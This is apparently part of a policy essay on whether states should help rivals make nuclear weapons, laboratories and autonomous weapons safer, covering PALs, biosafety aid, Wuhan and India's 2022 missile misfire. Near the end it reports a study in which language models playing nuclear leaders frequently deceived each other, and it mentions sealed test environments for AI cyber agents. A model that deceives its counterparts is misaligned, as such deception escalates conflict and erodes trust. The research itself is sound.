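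Law is one rival explanation. Under the NPT, the recognized nuclear powers promise not to help any "non-nuclear-weapon State" make or acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognizes only countries that exploded a device before 1967. China did so in 1964, so the promise did not rule out helping it, and the reason Agnew heard in 1982 looks weak. Pakistan was covered, though lawyers could dispute whether a lock helps a country acquire weapons it already has. American secrecy law was an obstacle in both cases, but not an absolute one, because a government that wants to help can often find a lawful or at least discreet way to do it. From the early 1970s, American scientists secretly advised France on its weapons, partly by telling French colleagues whether their ideas were on the right track, without handing over designs.

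Politics is a stronger rival explanation. In the Chinese case, engineers on both sides wanted to discuss weapons safety in 1994, but officials in Washington stopped them. Hecker recalls that the close ties with Chinese weapons scientists weakened because the approved program left out the subjects they cared about. Political decisions therefore caused part of the lack of trust between engineers. Governments, not engineers, also ended the Russian exchange. Ding's theory seems right about what complex help requires, but governments still decide whether the engineers may meet.

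Whether a state accepts foreign locks also depends on how it plans to use its weapons. *Beyond the Rubicon* (Arceneaux, 2019) examines when India, Pakistan and South Africa would give commanders the ability to use nuclear weapons, in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. It explains the timing by whether the state faces an enemy with stronger conventional forces, how seriously domestic opponents threaten the regime, and how much independence the military has. Pakistan faces a larger Indian army, which gives it a reason to give commanders that ability early. A state in that position may worry more about a lock that jams than about an officer who disobeys, and may turn down foreign devices even from a country it trusts.

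Four cases cannot separate these explanations. In both cases of refusal, the engineers' ties were weak or broken, but the political relationship was also difficult and American officials feared revealing secrets. The requests also differed, because the Soviet Union received only an idea, while China and Pakistan wanted more than the idea, which they could already read about in a library. A better test would be a case in which two hostile governments let their engineers work together for years on a complex device, or one in which friendly governments failed to cooperate because their engineers had never met.

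### Approval of new arsenals

Supporters of nonproliferation also objected that if the United States gave Pakistan locks soon after the 1998 tests, other governments might conclude that a country that defied the rules would be punished for a few years and then helped. The United States had spent decades trying to persuade countries not to build nuclear weapons, partly by denying them technology and imposing sanctions.

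Feaver and Niou (1996), in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation*, had already described the dilemma that denying a country technology makes its weapons more likely to be unsafe if it builds nuclear weapons anyway. In their model, the United States can condemn the country and hope it gives up its weapons, attack it, or accept the weapons and help make them safe. The best choice depends on whether American leaders are purists or pragmatists about proliferation, on the country's size, friendliness and tolerance for risk, and on how close it is to full deployment.

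Feaver and Niou model relations with a small enemy such as North Korea as a signaling game, in which each side must infer from the other's behavior what it is willing to do. The United States prefers that North Korea never deploy weapons, whatever type of opponent it is. North Korea prefers that the United States never attack. An early promise of safety assistance could undermine the American aim by making it easier for North Korea to deploy weapons.

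The model gives more support to helping an enemy great power that has already deployed its weapons. Attacking it could bring nuclear retaliation, and condemnation is unlikely to make it disarm, so a pragmatist has little choice but to help or do nothing. China in the 1990s fits this description. It was also a recognized nuclear power under the NPT, so helping it would not have rewarded proliferation. The approval objection therefore applies much more to Pakistan, the friendlier of the two, than to China.

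The harm from helping Pakistan depends on how much the help encourages other states to build nuclear weapons. To use invented numbers, if American help cut the yearly chance of an uncontrolled event in Pakistan from 1 percent to 0.5 percent for 25 years, it would prevent an average of 0.125 events. A new nuclear state that received no help, with a yearly chance of 1 percent, would add 0.25 events over the same period. The benefit would therefore disappear only if helping Pakistan raised the chance of one new nuclear state by 50 percentage points, which seems far too high for a shipment of locks. The threshold would be lower if the calculation included deliberate nuclear use, and a public offer would presumably encourage other states more than a secret one.

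### Weapons stored in parts

Pakistan was widely believed to store its warheads apart from its missiles, and perhaps the nuclear cores apart from the rest of the warhead. China also stored most of its warheads away from its missiles. A thief or rogue officer would therefore have to get several parts from different places and assemble them, which would give the government time to notice.

A lock is useful mainly on an assembled weapon. It could make assembled weapons seem safe enough to keep, and so lead a government to give up the simpler protection of storing its weapons unassembled. This would be risk compensation, like the Soviet alert discussed earlier, but it would last in peacetime as well as in a crisis.

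In another invented example, a thief has a 1 percent chance per year of breaking into each of two storage sites. If each site holds half of a weapon and the break-ins are independent, the chance of getting both halves is 0.01 percent. If one site holds the whole weapon behind a lock, the thief has a 1 percent chance of reaching it and must then defeat the lock. The assembled weapon is safer only if the thief would defeat the lock less than 1 percent of the time. An early mechanical lock might not have met this standard against a skilled thief with time to work, but a modern PAL probably would.

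The comparison overstates the advantage of separate storage if the same insider can enter both stores. It also leaves out crises, when troops would move the parts by road and assemble them in a hurry. A government may also assemble its weapons for reasons unrelated to locks, since a submarine on patrol, for example, has to carry complete weapons. A helper therefore does better to offer locks for weapons that the recipient already keeps assembled, or has firmly decided to assemble, than for weapons still in parts.

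### Protection against a government's own soldiers

Locks would have given Chinese leaders after 1989, or Musharraf after his coup against an elected prime minister, more power over their own armed forces. An outside state might hesitate to provide them because it could be helping an unpopular government survive. In Pakistan, people also disagreed about who the lawful commander was, and the locks would have worked for whoever held the codes.

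The outside state should probably still want locks on nuclear weapons. A government has little use for nuclear weapons against its own citizens, so locks add little to its ability to repress them. Without locks, a mutiny or civil war could leave several factions with usable warheads, and any of them might sell a warhead or threaten a neighboring country. Locks do give anyone planning a coup a reason to seize the codes, but guarding or changing a few codes is easier than protecting every weapon from every unit that handles it.

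A lock can stop a general from firing without orders, but it cannot make him fire when he refuses, as General Xu refused to lead his troops into Beijing. An armed drone that needs no soldier's consent would remove the chance of refusal, and a government could use it against a crowd. An outside state can therefore support locks on a rival's nuclear weapons without wanting the rival's whole army to become more obedient.

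## Biosafety help to foreign laboratories

Governments have helped foreign biological laboratories more freely than they have shared nuclear locks. France helped China build a laboratory for the deadliest viruses while American weapons scientists were out of contact with their Chinese counterparts. The United States spent hundreds of millions of dollars on laboratories in the former Soviet Union.

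If a contagious virus escapes from a laboratory, air travelers can carry it to any country, whereas an accidental warhead explosion destroys one place. In 2003 and 2004, after the SARS epidemic had ended, researchers in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught the virus at work. One infected student traveled home from Beijing by train, and her mother caught the disease and died. Health officials stopped these outbreaks early. A respiratory virus that isn't stopped early can spread worldwide, as COVID-19 did, whatever its origin.

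The helper's own loss from an event, L in the formula for net gain, is large for a contagious pathogen because the disease can spread to the helper's country. This is true even if the two governments are on good terms and nobody mistakes the leak for an attack. L is smaller for anthrax, which hardly ever spreads between people. When anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, more than 60 people died, all in or near the city. Other countries had more reason to fear the theft of Soviet anthrax than a leak.

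Biosafety is protection against accidental exposure to a pathogen or its accidental release. Biosecurity is protection against theft, misuse and deliberate release. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines the two terms roughly this way. Laboratories filter their exhaust air for biosafety, and lock their freezers and keep an inventory of the contents for biosecurity. Biosafety and biosecurity correspond to safety and security for weapons, except that biosecurity also covers misuse by the laboratory's own staff, which falls under use control for a weapon.

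Laboratories have four biosafety levels. The highest, called BSL-4 or P4, is for pathogens that spread easily, often kill and have no treatment. Staff work in sealed suits with their own air supply.

### The American program in the former Soviet states

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly built the world's largest program to develop them. By the late 1980s the program had about 50 institutes and 60,000 employees. After the Soviet collapse, as many as 15,000 underpaid scientists and other staff with relevant skills remained, along with large collections of pathogens. According to American officials cited in GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000), Iran and other countries had been trying harder since 1997 to obtain this expertise.

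The United States began paying these scientists to do civilian research in 1994 and spent about $20 million through 1999. The work then grew into the Biological Threat Reduction Program, a branch of Nunn-Lugar. The National Research Council's *The Biological Threat Reduction Program of the Department of Defense* (2007) puts the program's cost at more than $430 million for fiscal years 1998 to 2007, covering work in Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine.

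Some of the money paid to dismantle a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan and to destroy 150 tons of anthrax agent that the Soviet military had buried on an island in the Aral Sea. Most of the money went to biosafety, biosecurity and detecting outbreaks. At Vector, a Siberian institute that keeps one of the world's two official stocks of smallpox virus, the program planned fences, sensors, cameras, safer laboratory conditions and training for the guards. The first improvements there cost an estimated $1 million to $1.5 million.

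Outside Russia the program was more ambitious. It built or renovated central laboratories that could identify dangerous diseases, equipped mobile teams to respond to outbreaks, and trained staff in diagnosis, epidemiology and biosecurity. It also set up separate databases for reporting outbreaks and tracking pathogen stocks, and moved scattered collections into fewer, better-guarded buildings.

The Americans tried to keep their money out of weapons research. Several agencies reviewed each project, and grants went directly into scientists' bank accounts so that institute directors could not divert them. For the most sensitive projects, such as research on smallpox, the Pentagon wanted an American scientist to work in the laboratory, at about $250,000 a year. It said it would not fund this research unless Russia let the scientist in.

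Biosafety work also gave American officials routine access to laboratories that had once developed weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* explains. The National Research Council's committee visited several sites and found the security improvements necessary and impressive. It was less satisfied with the training, because some American instructors taught overly simple courses and contractors overlooked the long Soviet experience of guarding dangerous strains. The program had also designed its outbreak network with little local consultation, and it was unclear who would pay for it once American money stopped.

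Nobody knows how many leaks or thefts the aid prevented, because such events are rare and laboratories do not always report them. The largest gap was in Russia's military institutes. At least four had belonged to the Soviet weapons program, and Russia never let the Americans into them. Any continuing weapons work was more likely to be in closed institutes like these than in the laboratories the aid reached. A scientist could also learn a skill on an American grant and later use it in a closed institute, and GAO said no safeguard would prevent this.

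By 2011 the Pentagon had committed $71.2 million to biological work with Russia, but its new commitments had fallen to about $1.5 million a year, according to the National Academies. The work ended in 2013.

### Russia's accusations

After invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed that laboratories there were hiding American work on biological weapons. The United States had supported 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon office that runs the program, acknowledges that the United States had also given Ukraine's defense ministry three mobile laboratories for tracking disease in the armed forces.

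In 2022 the Pentagon replied in its *Fact Sheet on WMD Threat Reduction Efforts* that Ukraine owned and operated the laboratories. It added that until 2014 Russia sat on the board of the international center that funded very similar projects in Georgia, Kazakhstan and Armenia, and that Russia approved those projects while on the board.

In March 2022 the UN's disarmament chief said that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons program in Ukraine, but had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Biologists, including some Russians, examined documents that Russia had published and saw ordinary public health work. Russia then called a formal meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, which ended without agreement, and in November 2022 the Security Council rejected its proposal for an investigation. No evidence of weapons work has become public, but international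 inspectors have never examined the laboratories.

Russia has continued to press the claim. Lenta.ru's *США проведут расследование деятельности биолабораторий на Украине* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a foreign ministry official, Oleg Postnikov, complained that Moscow still had no proper answer. In June 2026 the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released files on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*.

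Gabbard accused earlier officials of lying about these laboratories. CBN's *Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Secret US-Funded Biolabs* (2026) reports that an assessment released with the files found that some of the laboratories were making deadly pathogens more dangerous, a practice known as gain-of-function research. The charge is serious, but it differs from Russia's, because scientists do such research for vaccines and forecasting as well as for weapons. The dispute over lying is also partly about the difference between running laboratories and supporting them. The Biden administration had denied that Washington ran laboratories in Ukraine, but the Pentagon had openly said in 2022 that it supported them.

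The episode adds the risk of accusations to C, the cost of helping. Vaccine research and weapons research use much of the same equipment, so a hostile government can describe almost any well-equipped laboratory as a weapons site. The accusation sounds more plausible when the money comes from a defense ministry. Funding from a health ministry might have spared both countries some of the trouble.

### The French agreement with Wuhan

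China asked France for help with a level-4 laboratory in 2003, the year of the SARS epidemic. Some French virologists feared China would use the technology to develop weapons, and the intelligence services warned the government, according to Chinascope, citing a book by the journalist Antoine Izambard. President Jacques Chirac's government went ahead anyway, and in October 2004 the two countries signed an agreement to cooperate against emerging infectious diseases.

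Yuan Zhiming, a senior Wuhan scientist, explained to the state newspaper China Daily that the laboratory follows the design of one in Lyon, with a sealed "box within a box" (Zhang 2020, *Virologist*). Construction began in 2011 and the building was ready in 2015. The French prime minister opened it in February 2017.

Under the agreement, France would provide a design and also scientists to supervise the work in Wuhan, about 50 of whom would spend five years there helping to train the staff. Mediapart, a French investigative outlet, found that none of them had taken up a post. The Daily Signal's *France Warned US in 2015 About China’s Wuhan Lab, Investigator Says* (2021) cites a report in Le Figaro that France gradually lost all supervision of the laboratory.

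Some Chinese researchers spent several years in Lyon learning to grow cells under biosafety level-4 conditions, and others trained in the United States or Australia. Inserm (2017), the French medical research institute that took part in the project, expected the Wuhan laboratory to open gradually, starting with less dangerous pathogens.

American visitors were less confident. In January 2018 State Department staff warned in a cable that the laboratory lacked highly trained technicians. In a note released by Senator Ron Johnson's office, a visiting US official wrote that the French laboratory provided no technical training for operations. This is compatible with Inserm's account, because a scientist who has learned to handle cells in a sealed suit may not know how to test the air filters or maintain the system that sterilizes liquid waste. Much of that knowledge is tacit, and long stays by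 French staff would have been a good way to pass it on.

According to Mediapart, senior French health and defense officials had warned that China would not keep the guarantees in the agreement. The order of events made a breach more likely to matter, because France could not take back its design once the building was up, while its scientists could be there only with China's continuing consent. In Russia, by contrast, the Pentagon paid project by project and could stop at any time. A helper keeps more influence if access and training come before the equipment, or at least with it.

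American intelligence agencies disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. Either way, the French arrangement had a weakness that officials in Paris saw before the pandemic.

### Containment as a capability

Biosafety aid can increase the amount of dangerous research while making each experiment safer. A level-4 laboratory lets scientists grow viruses that a careful institute would otherwise leave alone, whereas a coded lock does not let a warhead do anything new. The result resembles risk compensation, but it can happen without anyone feeling safer, because the laboratory makes the work possible.

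In 2000, GAO warned that American money might preserve Russia's ability to make biological weapons by keeping institutes open and scientists in practice. State and Defense officials agreed that it might. A former deputy chief of Biopreparat, which had run much of the Soviet program under civilian cover, believed its leaders tolerated foreign grants to preserve that ability, because they had no money of their own to keep the institutes intact.

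The usual reply is that the work would go on anyway, with worse containment. How good this reply is depends on three quantities. Let a be the yearly chance of a leak if the recipient does the work in a poor laboratory, b the chance if it does the same work in a good one, and w the probability that it would do the work at all without help. Suppose that with help it certainly does the work. Then the aid lowers the risk of a leak only if

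w > b / a

If a good laboratory cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent (both figures are invented), the aid reduces the risk as long as the work had only a little more than a 10 percent chance of going ahead without it. But if the new laboratory attracts five times as much dangerous work, the yearly chance with aid rises to about 0.5 percent, and the aid reduces the risk only if the original work had more than a 50 percent chance of going ahead anyway. These calculations leave out deliberate misuse of what the laboratory produces.

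There is good evidence that scientists often do dangerous work without the best containment. Scientists in Beijing were handling the SARS virus, and some were catching it, more than a decade before China had a level-4 laboratory. Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan institute's research on bat coronaviruses, said in 2020 that her group did this work at levels 2 and 3. Her statement supports the claim that scientists will do such research without a better laboratory. But it also weakens the case for building one, since a level-4 laboratory doesn't protect anyone from experiments done at lower levels elsewhere in the same institute.

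China might also have built a level-4 laboratory without France. After SARS, its government planned a national system of high-containment laboratories, and it had the money to seek help elsewhere. French refusal would probably have delayed the project, though it is hard to say for how long. Finishing the laboratory also did not determine what research it could do. According to the American visitor's note, Wuhan had permission to study Ebola, but the Chinese government did not allow anyone to import the virus.

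Russia in the 1990s provides the best evidence on the other side. Its government had cut funding for the institutes, so some of the research would probably have shrunk or stopped without foreign grants. American officials accepted this but argued that unemployed scientists would be more dangerous than employed ones, because they might sell their skills to Iran or a terrorist group.

The reply is therefore strongest for aid that guards what already exists. Vector would have had smallpox in its freezers whether or not the United States had paid for a fence, so w was close to 1. The reply is weaker for aid to a country's first level-4 laboratory, because the helper has to guess what the recipient would otherwise have built. It is weaker still for grants that pay for dangerous research.

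### The American turn of 2025

On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). It required agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research in "countries of concern," such as China, and in countries whose oversight fell short of American standards. Agencies also had to stop funding other biological research in those countries that could reasonably threaten health or security. Inside the United States, the order suspended federally funded gain-of-function research that met its definition of dangerous until a new policy was ready.

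Supporters of the order accepted that a leak abroad threatens the United States. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said that any nation doing such research endangers the world as well as its own people. But they concluded that the United States should stop paying for the work instead of making it safer. TRT World's *Trump cuts funding for 'gain-of-function' research* reports that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that no laboratory is immune from leaks. If so, better containment can reduce the danger but never remove it, and the remaining danger may be too great when a virus could start a pandemic. However, this argument works only if cutting the funding stops the research, and China can pay for its own.

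The new policy was due within 120 days but appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere and for all life sciences research, even harmless work, in countries of concern. It counts building or renovating biosafety level 3 and 4 laboratories as research. The policy would therefore prohibit a federally funded project like the French one in Wuhan, and apparently also a grant to repair the air filters of an existing Chinese laboratory.

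American agencies may fund research abroad that could pose a threat only after checking that the institution can oversee it properly and meets American standards. This complicates biosafety aid, because the laboratories that most need help are the least likely to pass. Yet the policy also commits the United States to improving laboratory biosafety and biosecurity worldwide. How agencies reconcile this commitment with the funding restriction depends largely on their detailed guidance, which the policy required by mid-November 2026. The 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the new review system are in place.

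CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who welcomed the effort to bring other countries up to American standards. Within the United States, he preferred spending on safe facilities and training over prohibition.

Cutting grants has also reduced contact with foreign laboratories. NIH awarded 38 percent fewer grants with foreign components in 2025 and 2026 than its average for the previous three years, according to internal data in The Economist's *America has slashed funding for biomedical science abroad*. NIH also stopped American universities from passing grant money to foreign partners. Passing on the money had given the universities a way to enforce safety conditions. One NIH program officer expected that applicants would hide foreign involvement and that oversight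 would become much weaker.

However, the old system had failed in an important case, because a grant gave access only as long as the recipient chose to cooperate. After the pandemic began, the Wuhan institute refused to work with its American research partner, and investigators could not obtain records of work that NIH had funded.

### Civilian recipients

Most of the laboratories in both programs were civilian, which made them easier to help than a warhead depot. They treated disease as well as studied it, they published much of their work, and their scientists already met foreigners at conferences. An American could visit a Kazakh laboratory without learning Kazakhstan's war plans. But a civilian laboratory can pass its skills to a military one that is closed to foreigners.

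AI developers have borrowed graded containment from biology. Anthropic, an American AI company, modeled the "AI safety levels" in its 2023 safety policy on biosafety levels, requiring stricter safeguards for more capable systems. The policy covers the company's own models and does not address help to a rival.

Such help could raise the same problem as a level-4 laboratory. A sealed computer environment keeps a cyber agent from reaching outside networks during testing, but it may also allow developers to build an agent they would otherwise consider too dangerous to run. A state that offers a rival this technology would need to know whether the rival is already testing such agents without it. This would be hardest to find out in the rival's military laboratories.

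## India's accidental missile launch of 2022

On the evening of March 9, 2022, an Indian air force crew accidentally fired a supersonic cruise missile, which crashed in Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The incident shows how Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, responded when its rival's safety measures failed. FAS's *Flying Under The Radar* (2022) mentions one earlier case between nuclear powers, in which a Soviet missile strayed far off course and landed in China in September 1986.

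### Seven minutes on Pakistani radar

At 18:43:43 Pakistani time, Pakistan's air force detected a fast object near Sirsa, 104 kilometers inside India. It was flying at about 40,000 feet and 2.5 to 3 times the speed of sound. It went southwest for 70 to 80 kilometers, turned northwest, crossed the border at 18:46:45 and hit the ground near Mian Channu, 124 kilometers inside Pakistan, at 18:50:29. Pakistan therefore had 3 minutes and 44 seconds between the border crossing and the impact.

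Pakistani officers showed journalists a map of this route the next day and called their response perfect. Indian officials said the map was wrong and that the missile was launched near Ambala, about 175 kilometers from where Pakistan had first detected it. FAS finds this more likely, because India has a known base for the missile near Ambala and none near Sirsa. The Pakistanis also thought the missile had been heading for an Indian test range before it turned. Indian sources said it was following a route stored for wartime, without a real target at the end. If the Indian accounts are right, Pakistan missed the start of the flight and misjudged where the missile was meant to go.

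India could not stop the missile after launch because this type apparently has no self-destruct mechanism. Several airliners were close to its path, and India had not warned pilots because the launch was an accident.

India did not warn Pakistan. Deccan Herald's *A broken arrow raises serious questions* reports that, according to Pakistani officials, nobody used the hotline between the two countries' directors of military operations, and that India neither disputed this nor explained it. On March 10 Pakistan summoned India's top diplomat in Islamabad to protest, according to DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan*. India admitted the launch on March 11 and called it "deeply regrettable." By then Pakistan had halted all flights for nearly six hours. It had also reportedly put frontline bases and strike aircraft on high alert, which lasted until March 14.

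### The official explanations

India first blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance, but officials soon blamed human error instead. On August 23 the air force announced that three officers had departed from standard procedures, Kadidal (2022) reported for the defense publisher Janes. The air force dismissed all three. India had a financial reason to prefer this explanation, as FAS points out. In January it had agreed to sell the missile, the BrahMos, to the Philippines for about $375 million. A buyer would worry less about a careless crew than about a faulty weapon.

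More details came out because one of the officers, Wing Commander Abhinav Sharma, challenged his dismissal in the Delhi High Court. The inquiry had examined 16 witnesses, according to Editorji's *IAF reveals what led to accidental BrahMos missile firing towards Pakistan*. In March 2024 the air force told the court that the missile's "combat connectors" had remained connected to a junction box (Negi 2024, *What Caused Accidental Firing Of BrahMos Missile That Landed In Pakistan?*). Kazmi, an analyst at a Pakistani think tank, quotes a finding that the crew knew this and failed to stop the launcher's commander from "committing an unsafe act." The vehicle is called a Mobile Autonomous Launcher, but nobody has suggested that AI played a part in the launch.

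This explanation is incomplete. Indian defense sources had said that a launch requires someone to bypass mechanical and software locks and enter launch codes. A connected cable does not explain who did this, or why. Apparently nobody meant to attack Pakistan, so the event was a safety failure, but the locks and codes were use control measures that should also have prevented it.

The Indian government decided against a court martial, calling it "inexpedient" in such a sensitive case. It put its loss at 240 million rupees, about $3 million. Scroll.in's *Accidental firing of missile into Pakistan caused loss of Rs 24 crore* reports that Pakistan rejected what it called India's "purported closure" of the matter and asked for a joint investigation. Kazmi suggests that the launch may have been deliberate.

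### Why Pakistan did not retaliate

Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, told a rally on March 13 that his country could have responded but had shown restraint, according to Firstpost's *Missile malfunction* (2022). Restraint was easier because the missile had damaged only civilian property. The Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan* (2022) emphasizes that it hit neither civilians nor a military target. That was partly luck, and Pakistan could not confirm that the missile was unarmed until it had landed. In a crisis, India's missiles would be more likely to carry warheads and be programmed with real targets.

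The two countries were also at peace. Pakistani officials said they had not tried to shoot the missile down because their peacetime procedures differ from those used in wartime or during an escalation. In the crisis of February 2019, when Indian aircraft bombed a site near Balakot in Pakistan, the Pakistani military activated the authority that directs its nuclear weapons, as a signal to India. FAS believes the same accident, with the same Indian silence, could have made that crisis very dangerous. India's lawyer told the Delhi court that the missile could have led to "a situation of war," according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos which landed in Pakistan could have led to warlike situation*.

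Pakistan also had time to investigate. No second missile followed, and a government that expects no attack loses little by spending two days finding out what happened. This fits Schelling's view that wars start with decisions rather than accidents. Pakistan might have less time in a future crisis. FAS reports that India increasingly stores missiles in sealed tubes with the warhead already attached, which shortens the time India needs to launch them and gives Pakistan a reason to speed up its own procedures.

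Finally, a state starting a war would be unlikely to fire a single missile at nothing important. This reason would probably have remained the most convincing in a crisis, though Pakistan might then have mistaken a lone missile for a warning shot or an attempt to kill a commander. India's admission would have mattered much less because it came two days after the launch.

### Errors that many weapons share

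Automated weapons had already killed people by mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot's computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radar. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic identity check. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

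Soldiers supervised the batteries, but a Pentagon advisory board later concluded that the army had trained them to trust the software. Better training might help. Samotin (2026) found in a survey experiment that 236 West Point cadets were less inclined than the general public to over-rely on AI recommendations, although answering a survey is very different from having a minute to identify an incoming object.

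The victims of the Patriot errors were American or allied, and Britain could investigate with American help, so the errors did not start a conflict. A rival would have less information and less reason to believe what it was told. Autonomous weapons would make it harder in several other ways for the rival to judge what had happened.

The Indian error involved one crew and one launcher, but a software fault may be present in every copy of the software. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 study of how software contributes to military accidents, attributes this to a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the system ran. Any other battery that had run the same software for as long would have had the same problem.

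A shared fault also changes how accidents look to a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 100 drones has one chance in 1,000 per day of crossing a border by mistake. On average, one drone strays every ten days. If the faults are independent, the drones nearly always stray one at a time. If the same conditions trigger the same fault in all of them, nothing may happen for years, and then 100 drones cross together. The average is the same, but the second event looks like a planned attack. (The owner can at least correct every drone with one software update.)

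The 2022 flight was also too short for the two governments to have held a useful conversation before it ended, but only one missile was in the air and neither country had an automatic system set to respond to it. If Pakistan had used a system that automatically fired at the launch site, and India had used one that fired back, the two countries could have exchanged fire several times before either government knew about the first exchange.

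India had a crew to question, but still took more than five months to announce a cause. The operators of an autonomous weapon may know only that they switched it on and that it attacked something. Good electronic records could be more reliable than India's 16 witnesses, but a government may not want to show a rival how its weapons choose targets.

### What wargames and surveys have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) drew on a wargame in which China, the United States and American allies all used large numbers of autonomous systems. According to Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, China followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the American side. China later sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a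 crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game, and China fired missiles at their fleets.

RAND concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. However, the trouble came from a plan that the other side could not interpret and from players' readiness to destroy machines because they thought it was a minor step, not from a breakdown of the machines. This was only one game, and other players might have behaved differently.

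Whether an incident kills anyone seems to strongly affect how a state responds. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) studied how American officers and other players responded when a fictional country shot down one of their aircraft. All three teams that lost a crew approved strikes on that country's forces. None of the four teams that lost a drone approved strikes, according to Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more conflicts?* (2019). Seven teams is a small sample, and the shootdowns were deliberate, unlike India's launch, but the result suggests that Pakistan showed restraint in 2022 in large part because no one died.

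More recent exercises have dealt with AI acting on its own. For *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran one scenario four times at RAND, with 50 players in all, including current and former American officials. The players acted as the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first they did not know who was responsible, but a week later in the scenario they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

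If players blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in closing down networks. These policies were incompatible, so players asked for a way to tell an accident from an intentional attack. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them toward more aggressive action. Accidents caused by a shared software fault could create the same pressure, because they may well recur.

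In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear states in 21 simulated crises. The program randomly replaced some of the models' chosen actions with more aggressive ones and notified only the model affected. This happened at least once in 18 of the games. No model told its opponent that such an act was unintended, even though the instructions prompted it to consider doing so, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate.

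One game ended in all-out nuclear war because a model chose it, and two did because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* (2026), a critique of the study, highlights this ratio and questions how Payne designed and interpreted the accidents. Payne attributes the opponents' suspicion to the familiar human bias of explaining others' actions by their character instead of their circumstances. But the models also deceived one another often, so suspicion was reasonable. All three models are now outdated, and their behavior doesn't show how a human cabinet would respond.

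Public surveys add a little evidence. In *Out of the Loop Again*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) asked people in Britain about a Russian nuclear threat. When the threat relied on an automated launch system, the share who expected Russia to use nuclear weapons by mistake was more than 13 percentage points higher. The public may therefore find it easier to believe in an accident when a machine is involved. Intent also affected support for using force in six American survey experiments by Roblin. Support was highest when respondents read that civilian deaths had been accidental, and lower when the deaths had been foreseeable or intentional, according to Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?*. However, those respondents were judging their own country's forces, and the experimenter had told them the intent, which a government under attack has to infer.

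None of these studies tests whether the decision to retaliate changes when a rival blames the same strike on AI rather than on a human. That test would be the most useful for the argument about helping a rival.

### Fewer accidents and more suspicion

Making weapons safer changes what a rival should conclude when one of them strikes. Let a be the number of deliberate attacks a state suffers over some long period, and m the number of accidental strikes. If its leaders know nothing else about a strike, then

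probability that it is an attack = a / (a + m)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that state B's forces would hit state A ten times on purpose and ten times by accident. Any given strike then has a 50 percent chance of being deliberate. If B makes accidents ten times rarer and its intentions don't change, A suffers 11 strikes instead of 20, but the chance that any given strike is deliberate rises to 10/11, or about 91 percent.

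Whether this leads to more mistaken retaliation depends on how sure A's leaders must be that a strike was deliberate before they retaliate. If 40 percent is enough, they would have retaliated against all ten accidents before, but would now retaliate against only one. If they require 80 percent, they would previously have held back and looked for more evidence. Now they would retaliate at once against all 11 strikes, including the accident, so mistaken retaliation rises from none to one even though B's weapons have become much safer.

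The formula for net gain in the first section assumed that L, A's loss from an accident, is the same with or without help. If each accident is more likely to start a war when accidents are rarer, L is higher with help. When help makes accidents ten times rarer, A still gains, before subtracting the cost of helping, unless L rises at least tenfold. A smaller rise in L can cancel a smaller improvement. In the original example, help lowered the yearly chance of an accident from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, so a rise of one third in L would cancel the whole benefit.

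In practice, leaders have other evidence. Suppose that an accident is 50 times as likely as an attack to involve a lone, unarmed missile landing in open country. If leaders initially expect ten attacks for each accident, this evidence changes the odds of attack to accident from 10:1 to 10:50, and the probability of an attack falls from 91 percent to about 17 percent. The BrahMos provided this sort of evidence, but a hundred armed drones with a shared fault would not.

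### Telling a rival about an accident

Safer weapons make the remaining accidents look deliberate, so a state that improves its weapons has more reason to explain any accident within minutes. It also has some reason to disclose accidents that harmed nobody, such as a drone that strayed and returned. If it hides all of these, a rival will underestimate how often the state's weapons go wrong. But disclosure can embarrass a government, discourage buyers and show an enemy where a weapon is unreliable.

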